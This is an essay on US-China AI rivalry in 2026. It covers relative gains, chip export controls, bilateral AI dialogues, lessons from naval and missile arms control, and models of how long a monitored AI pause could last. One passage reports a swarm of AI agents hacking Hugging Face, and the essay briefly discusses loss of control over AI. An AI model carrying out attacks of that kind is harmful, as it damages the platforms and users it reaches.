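Chinese companies' willingness to publish their model weights is better evidence for Beijing's cooperative account than anything its diplomats have said. Americans, too, can download and use Kimi K3.1 Pro. Commercial motives may be enough to explain the releases, because free models attract developers and make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. But a government with an r near 1 would surely have tried harder to stop them.

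Lim and Kok report that Beijing takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Beijing would have reason to object even at r = 0, because a limit that froze Chinese AI at a lower level would be an absolute loss for Chinese patients and companies. Such a limit would also preserve an American lead that China regards as a threat, which gives Beijing a second reason to object.

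### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing. China called the accusation groundless, as Lim and Kok report.

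A government that cares only about its own country's gains would still object to foreign copying that cost its companies sales. American companies forbid the use of their models to build competitors, and Washington might defend them against a foreign copier for the same reason it defends film studios against piracy. An accusation of copying reflects relative-gains reasoning only if Washington also counts China's faster progress as part of the harm.

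In June, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the Treasury secretary's warning. His language was stronger by September, when *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quoted him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, this would mean that hardly any Chinese gain in AI was tolerable. The timing suggests bargaining, since Xi was due in Washington about two weeks after the remark. Within two weeks, Bessent was in New York negotiating with Vice-Premier He Lifeng about an AI dialogue.

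American companies have made similar arguments. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown to improve safety but also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so this warning also serves its financial interests. But a slowdown would reduce Anthropic's revenue, which makes the essay harder to dismiss as marketing.

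### What the governments agreed in 2026

The two presidents' first summit of the year, in Beijing in May, produced little on AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed to launch AI safety talks, but Lim and Kok say they discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) doesn't mention AI. It lists an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods, and a promise to address American worries about rare earths.

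The summit did create a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods, and the two sides later agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports in each direction. Governments worried about relative gains would design a deal much like this, with equal amounts on both sides and no goods that would strengthen the other's military. But equal amounts are also easy to defend to voters, and they don't necessarily benefit both countries equally.

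Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a firmer commitment on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight. The governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

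The White House called its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

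China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had already held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Yicai's *Commerce Ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI* (2026). China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's headline (2026). Officials had held a separate AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions.

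Chinese negotiators wanted something more specific for the November session. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described plans to agree on what counts as a major AI risk and on which incidents each side must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't. The account also called for more countries to take part. These reporting rules would have gone well beyond an exchange of views.

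Bessent's public expectations were more modest. On 10 November he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a full session that month. In AsiaOne's report of his account after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent mentioned neither a separate session nor shared rules on testing or reporting.

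Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extended an older one to other major operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work.

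Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is nearly true of all the year's AI agreements, though each could burden one side a little more than the other.

| Agreement in 2026 | What each side gives up | Who may give up more |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Some secrecy about failures | The side with more accidents or more advanced models |
| Sharing of testing practices | Some know-how | Probably the United States, whose companies test stronger models |
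| Human involvement in major military operations | Some speed in combat | The side that relies more on autonomous weapons |

The incident channel may also provide intelligence. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The gains cancel if China learns as much about American weaknesses, but if one side is more open, the talks slightly improve the other's relative position.

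The simplest explanation for the channel is fear of accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Lim and Kok describe growing demands for common safety standards after such incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the channel requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not that they have strategic trust. He thought it could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. But contact failed in an earlier crisis, when American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

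The governments' refusals are more revealing than their agreements. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That is almost purely relative-gains reasoning. But Trump also had a reason that doesn't involve China. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A president who thinks safety rules are bad for the economy would reject them even without a foreign rival.

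Washington also tightened its chip controls the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned users. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

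American chip sellers stand to lose business in all those countries, so this is another case of the United States accepting lost sales to slow China down. The exclusion reduces the cost by sparing some American customers. Domestic politics may have influenced the timing. Morrison Foerster's lawyers mention predictions of intense congressional oversight, and the administration was dealing with spying allegations connected to Nvidia, which China had called groundless.

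The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Bureau normally writes its own. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Bessent's department was therefore leading the talks with China while helping to write the restrictions on it. He seems to have seen no contradiction, and there is none if the talks cover only accidents and autonomous weapons.

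### Has the concern grown?

AI is far more valuable than it was in 2022. If concern for relative gains rose with that value, the United States should have held China further and further behind. One rough measure of China's lag is how much faster the best American chip was than the best one Nvidia could sell in China. The figures are Nvidia's published speeds for a common type of AI calculation, in trillions of operations per second.

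| Date | Best chip for China | Best chip for Americans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | A100: 312 | A100: 312 | 1 |
| Early 2023 | H800: 989 | H100: 989 | 1 |
| Mid-2024 | H20: 148 | H100: 989 | 6.7 |
| After the December 2025 decision | H200: 989 | B200: 2,250 | 2.3 |

The measure ignores memory and the connections between chips, which were the H800's main handicap, and it doesn't count how many chips China can get. Even so, the gap Washington enforced widened until the spring of 2025, when even the H20 was off the market, and then shrank while AI kept becoming more valuable. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, so the ratio grows again whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip.

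Holding China back became more damaging to the United States in 2025, so the H200 decision doesn't show that American officials had become less worried. In the earlier example, A loses 10 and B loses 40 when A imposes the restriction. If r is 0.5, A's utility is −10 + 20 = 10, so A imposes it. Now suppose B learns to retaliate by withholding minerals, and A loses another 20 and B another 5. A's utility becomes −30 + 22.5 = −7.5, so A lifts the restriction although its r hasn't changed. China's rare-earth controls may have had this effect. If they did, the H200 decision is better evidence of Chinese leverage than of American preferences.

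The case that the desire for an advantage has grown relies mostly on officials' statements, the strongest of which came shortly before negotiations. But Sullivan had already called for the largest possible lead in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which left little room for that desire to grow. Washington's willingness to make sacrifices for the lead has changed more clearly since then, depending on company revenue, China's ability to retaliate and which officials were in charge.

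The evidence for China is thinner, but it also suggests that China has persistently sought a relative advantage. Beijing already aimed to lead in AI by 2030 before the United States imposed export controls on chips, and the controls gave it a stronger reason to avoid American chips. Its restrictions on mineral exports have followed the trade dispute more closely than progress in AI.

The two governments have also continued to find things to agree on. In 2024 they held only one meeting on AI and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added an incident channel, a continuing dialogue and an understanding about other major military operations. None of these steps requires either country to train a smaller model or buy fewer chips. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in terms of scaling back the competition itself.

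## What terms of mutual AI restraint can rivals who watch each other's gains accept?

An agreement to limit chips or training runs has to contain numbers, and terms that sound equal can have very unequal effects. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 70. Both governments could describe any of these terms as equal treatment:

| Terms | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower's share of the leader's total |
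|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Common ceiling of 100, which both reach | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Both cut by 20% | 80 | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| Both cut by 20 units | 80 | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Both add 20 units | 120 | 90 | 30 | 75% |

A freeze preserves the leader's position, while a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. Equal percentage cuts keep the ratio between the rivals' capabilities the same but shrink the absolute gap.

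Whether the gap or the ratio matters more depends on what the compute is for. If each unit runs one more AI agent in a cyber operation, the gap is the number of extra agents the leader can run. For training better models, the ratio is probably the better guide. If the leader has 100 units and the follower has 70, and the follower's compute doubles every six months, the follower needs about three months to reach the leader's present level. If both sides grew by equal amounts until they had 1,000 and 970 units, the gap would still be 30, but the follower would be only about eight days behind.

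A cap on one use of compute can also leave the two sides with very different amounts for everything else. Suppose the leader has 100 units, the follower has 70, and neither may put more than 50 into training. If both train up to the cap, the leader has 50 units left to run its models and the follower has 20.

Each government will compare the terms with what it expects to happen without them. A freeze would keep the gap between rivals where it is. If the follower expects to catch up in two years and the leader expects to pull further ahead, each may think that the freeze favours the other.

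Suppose the leader stays at 100 and the gap would stay at 30 without an agreement. Restraint gives each side a safety benefit worth 20, and for each unit the gap changes, one side gains 1 and the other loses 1. Both would then accept any limit for the follower between 50 and 90, which allows a freeze at 70 but not parity. If each unit of the gap matters twice as much, the range narrows to between 60 and 80. If the safety benefit also triples, the range widens to between 40 and 100, and parity becomes barely acceptable to the leader.

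Two governments that can choose any compute limit in that range could in principle pick limits that preserve the balance of power between them, if they could agree on what that balance was. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that relative gains block an agreement only if states can't promise not to exploit their gains later and also can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power.

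### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used ratios. The text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) sets these limits on each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
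| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

With some exceptions, the five powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years.

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American total, not 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed, but Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's at 70%, below that threshold, and 67% larger at 60%, above it. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the American delegation knew Japan would settle for 60% and could hold out for it.

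Japan still had good reasons to sign. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw an advantage in limits that would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without a treaty, the United States, with its much larger economy, could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three.

In a side agreement, the United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications in many of their Pacific possessions. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, so an American fleet attacking Japan would have had to fight far from a major base. This made the American lead harder to use against Japan, which could therefore tolerate a larger gap in ships. An AI agreement could similarly let the leader keep more compute but restrict the military uses that its rival fears most.

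Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which lapsed after 31 December 1936 (note reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge*, 1935). Tokyo wanted to replace the treaty's ratios with a common upper limit, arguing that advances in ships and aircraft meant the old inequality no longer left Japan secure. In his *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed regret and answered this complaint about relative position with an argument about absolute gains, saying that the treaties had promoted the collective interests of all the signatories.

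The other powers refused Japan parity, and it left the naval talks in January 1936. According to the press report *Naval Policy*, a Japanese spokesman said Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level. The next year Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the treaty's size limit.

The ratio's failure doesn't prove that unequal terms can't last. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its armed forces had gained power over its civilian politicians. A government that planned to conquer much of Asia would probably have found equal limits too tight as well. The ratio lasted for 14 years because Japan at first thought it better than an unlimited race, and it failed when Japan's leaders no longer thought so.

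### Missiles

In 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that set equal limits on missile defences. They also signed a five-year agreement that roughly froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had more of these launchers, so the United States accepted a lower limit.

| Launchers allowed in 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
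|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Either side could add submarine launchers if it scrapped older ones, but that did not change the totals.

The agreement left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had many more. It also did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and American forces had more than twice as many warheads as Soviet forces. The Soviet Union was still building launchers, while the United States had stopped, so Washington expected to be better off with a freeze than without one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers often pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, and that the Nixon administration did so when negotiating the missile defence treaty. A government that cares about relative gains may therefore want an agreement because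 it expects to gain an advantage over its rival.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that the Soviet Union would eventually put several warheads on each of its missiles too, and would then benefit from having more and larger missiles. His amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that did not limit American intercontinental forces to a lower level than the Soviet Union's. The Senate passed it 56 to 35. In 1974 the two governments agreed that each could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers in total, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. Including bombers in the total made equality easier to reach, because each side could choose its own mix.

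An agreement that allows one side a higher total is easy to criticize, even when the other side has advantages that make up for it. AI negotiators might face the same problem if one country had more chips and the other had better ones. A single total covering several kinds of chip would be easier to defend in public than separate limits, but the two sides would have to agree on how many chips of one kind equal one of another.

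### Why patient rivals bargain harder

Patience makes governments less likely to cheat on an agreement but more likely to hold out for better terms. Fearon studied both effects by modelling cooperation in two phases. In the first, two states each hold out for the agreement they prefer until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that agreement.

Let x be A's share of the benefits under the agreement A prefers and y its share under the one B prefers. Each year without cooperation costs the two states c₁ and c₂. Let ρ be the discount rate, which is low when governments care a lot about the future. If they don't settle at once, the average delay is

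(x − y) / (ρ[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

The table applies Fearon's formulas to invented inputs. It sets x to 0.7 and y to 0.3. Each side loses 0.1 for every year without cooperation, and a lone cheater gets 2 a year.

| Discount rate | Longest period of hidden cheating the threat can deter | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 4.2 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 10.6 years | 25 years |

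Halving the discount rate doubles both figures. A greater shared danger helps more. If each side loses 0.5 instead of 0.1 for each year without cooperation, the average delay at a 10% discount rate falls from 5 years to 2.5, and the threat can deter 3.9 years of hidden cheating. States should also settle faster when the benefits of cooperation are short-lived, so a temporary pause in AI development may be easier to negotiate than permanent limits.

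The delays depend on there being only two possible agreements. If states can offer any split and know each other's minimum terms, most bargaining models predict they will settle at once. But governments seldom know each other's minimum terms, and a government can show that its own minimum is high by waiting. In June 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles opposed giving up American bargaining power for little in return because he thought the Soviet economy couldn't keep matching American military output. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out. An American government that expects export controls to weaken China's AI industry, or a Chinese one that expects to make its own advanced chips soon, could reason the same way.

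### Inspectors who see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to limiting arms is the risk that inspectors will learn too much. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev doubted that American inspectors would look only for forbidden weapons, telling an American diplomat, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so the states can't make a deal even if both would be better off with one.

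The Washington treaty didn't need inspectors because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, partly because a country could turn airliners into bombers. Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might disclose stocks of war material that had fallen dangerously low. Britain had promised to help defend France, and its ministers feared that the French would stop relying on the promise if they saw how little Britain had.

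Satellites later let the superpowers count missile silos without entering each other's territory, which made SALT I possible. But satellites couldn't reliably count the small mobile missiles that the two sides banned in 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same access. The final treaty limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

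Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, but satellite images don't show what their chips are computing. Inspectors who examined those computations could learn a company's training methods or discover what its military customers were doing. A state that is behind in AI might also fear revealing that it had fewer working chips than its rival believed, as Britain did with its ammunition. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

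A device that reported only the size of each training run would be the closest equivalent to the missile sensor. Barnett suggests that if neither side trusted such devices, each could disconnect its AI chips and let the other check that the power was off. That would reveal much less, but both countries would lose the income from running their existing models.

### How long a pause could last

Inspectors also have to find cheating while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause by a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and their compute keeps growing.

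If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, the capability gap stays the same but the response window shrinks. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that starts to cheat after a year therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7 months.

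The two governments must pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating within that window. In the model, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each side and a race 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time and 1 if it does, because they then race. Let p be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

so p has to be at least 32%. Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month on average achieves this if m is at least 0.383 divided by the window in months. It costs each side 27m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither side will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months long.

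| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In the model, cooperation fails after month 18.9, when its value to each side falls below 1, the value of racing. It lasts until month 25.5 if the agreement also makes the follower do as much safety research as the leader, because cooperation is then safer and so worth more. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two sides can't agree at all.

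The window shrinks because compute grows. In this model, an agreement that froze both countries' compute as well as their research would keep the window at 12 months. It would also limit the chips that companies use to serve their customers, so it would cost more than freezing research alone.

#### Closer rivals and less trusting ones

Rivals that are more alike need more monitoring because each has less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two sides can't agree at the original price of monitoring but can at half that price.

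If two rivals are level, a cheater moves ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead does no serious harm. If a cheater needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. Fairness therefore conflicts with enforcement, because a common ceiling may be the only limit the follower considers fair, but once the follower has caught up, each side has less warning if the other cheats.

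The rivals' expectations about a race also affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control at stake, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

Gan's payoffs leave out concern for the rival's gains, but we can add it by subtracting r times the rival's payoff from each side's own. At r = 0.1, the window must be about 9.1 months long, and cooperation lasts until about month 10. At any r above about 0.22, the two sides can't agree even at the start. Halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement possible again at r = 0.5, though only for about five months. So in this model, even a modest concern for relative gains greatly reduces the room for agreement, and lower monitoring costs can restore some of it.

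#### What the dates depend on

The months are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario, and chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring as illustrations. Some of the other assumptions matter a great deal:

- Inspectors never raise false alarms, and a country can restart its AI development at once. A two-month delay in restarting moves the end from month 18.9 to month 10.9.
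- A follower that overtakes the paused leader gains something valuable straight away. If only reaching the final stage of AI development counted, cheating would not pay, because the leader would still get there first after the pause.
- The leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, however much its compute grew. If growing compute shortened that time as well, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

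The threat to restart a race can also fail because the race is too dangerous. In the basic model, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the scenario's own figure of 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat isn't believable at first. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 until month 10.4.

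### Narrow limits and broad pauses

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons needs much less monitoring, because a government has little to gain by breaking it. Suppose secret automation gives the cheater a speed advantage worth 2, while the added risk of an accidental launch lowers each side's payoff by 5. Cheating then changes the cheater's utility by 2 − 5 + 5r, which is negative for any r below 0.6. Needing little monitoring is an advantage here, because proper checks would be extremely intrusive and inspectors would have to see how a country controls its nuclear forces. The ban also doesn't require either country to give up much of a lead, which may be why the United States and China have agreed on measures of this kind and not on limits to training.

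A broad pause would require far more. The version Barnett describes would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track production of new chips. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since otherwise the size limit would have to keep falling. Companies could keep running existing models that weren't dangerous.

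The possible benefit is also much larger. In Gan's scenario, a 36-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%, provided that the first country to finish developing its AI safely can also end the danger from the other. If it can't, a race carries a 99% risk, and a 24-month pause lowers it only to 79%. A ban on automated nuclear launch would not reduce this risk.

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that American and Chinese interests coincide on the most extreme dangers but diverge on relative gains and the distribution of power. Most limits on general-purpose AI affect both kinds of interest. A cap on training compute makes it less likely that anyone loses control of an AI, but it also determines how fast China can catch up.

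Arms control negotiators have sometimes dropped the part of an agreement that was hardest to check. Washington and Moscow spent years arguing about how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. In 1963 they banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Both kept testing underground to develop weapons. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centres might have the same weakness if smaller ones became powerful enough to train dangerous models.

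### Countries outside the agreement

The Washington treaty tried to stop its members from arming outsiders. They could not build warships above the treaty's limits for another country, and they could not give or sell their own warships to one. Two countries that paused AI development would need similar rules for chips.

Suppose the leader and the follower freeze their compute at 100 and 70 units, and a third country has 20. If the third country's compute doubles every year, it passes the follower in about 22 months and the leader in about 28. If export controls slow the doubling to every two years, these times double. Better algorithms would shorten them. Barnett's lowest estimate is that algorithms improve threefold each year. Even at that rate, a third country whose compute doubles yearly would need only about 11 months to match what the leader could do at the start of the pause.

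The third country could upset the agreement without being hostile. If it were a close American ally, Beijing might count its progress as an American gain and no longer believe that both leading countries had stopped advancing. Researchers could also move there to escape restrictions at home.

For now, a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so the two leaders and the countries that host these companies could limit supply. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might manage a few holdouts. This becomes harder if countries stockpile chips because they expect a ban. A pause between two countries therefore has to be short or bring in others before they catch up. More members would mean more arguments about shares, but a country that held out for better terms would risk being left out.

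### What one side can do alone

A leader could pause without an agreement. In Gan's scenario, it could stop for 12 months before the follower caught up, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length. But the pause would use up the leader's entire lead, so a government that cares about relative gains is unlikely to try it.

The leading state could instead keep developing AI and try to convince its rival that it wouldn't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. If Washington succeeded, Beijing would have less reason to attack first and could tolerate a larger American lead in an agreement. In the earlier example, A signed only if it saw less than a one-in-three chance that B would fight,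 so a signal that lowered A's estimate from 40% to 30% would be enough for A to sign.

A government can promise restraint more convincingly by putting up a deposit that it loses only if it breaks its promise than by simply spending money as a signal. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful government, while an aggressive one would gain another 90 by dominating its rival later. The aggressive government would match any sum the peaceful one was willing to spend, so spending wouldn't tell them apart. With a deposit worth 120, even the aggressive government would do better to keep its word. But very advanced AI might make its owner so rich and powerful that no deposit would be large enough, and Patell and Guest call such schemes speculative.

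Public promises have a similar weakness, because a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation, and the next president might have different aims. Yet the uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

The most convincing signal would be making the abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would have to believe that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Inventions made with a restricted model could also be dangerous in themselves.

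These objections are strongest if China is sure that the United States will soon be able to dominate it. But Beijing doesn't know whether AI can provide such power, whether the United States will get it first or how long it would last. With that much doubt, a modest signal might be enough to prevent an attack. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay to fix security flaws in open-source software, which both countries use. This would make Chinese networks harder to attack as well as American ones, so Washington would give up a little of its ability to exploit a lead in cyber operations.
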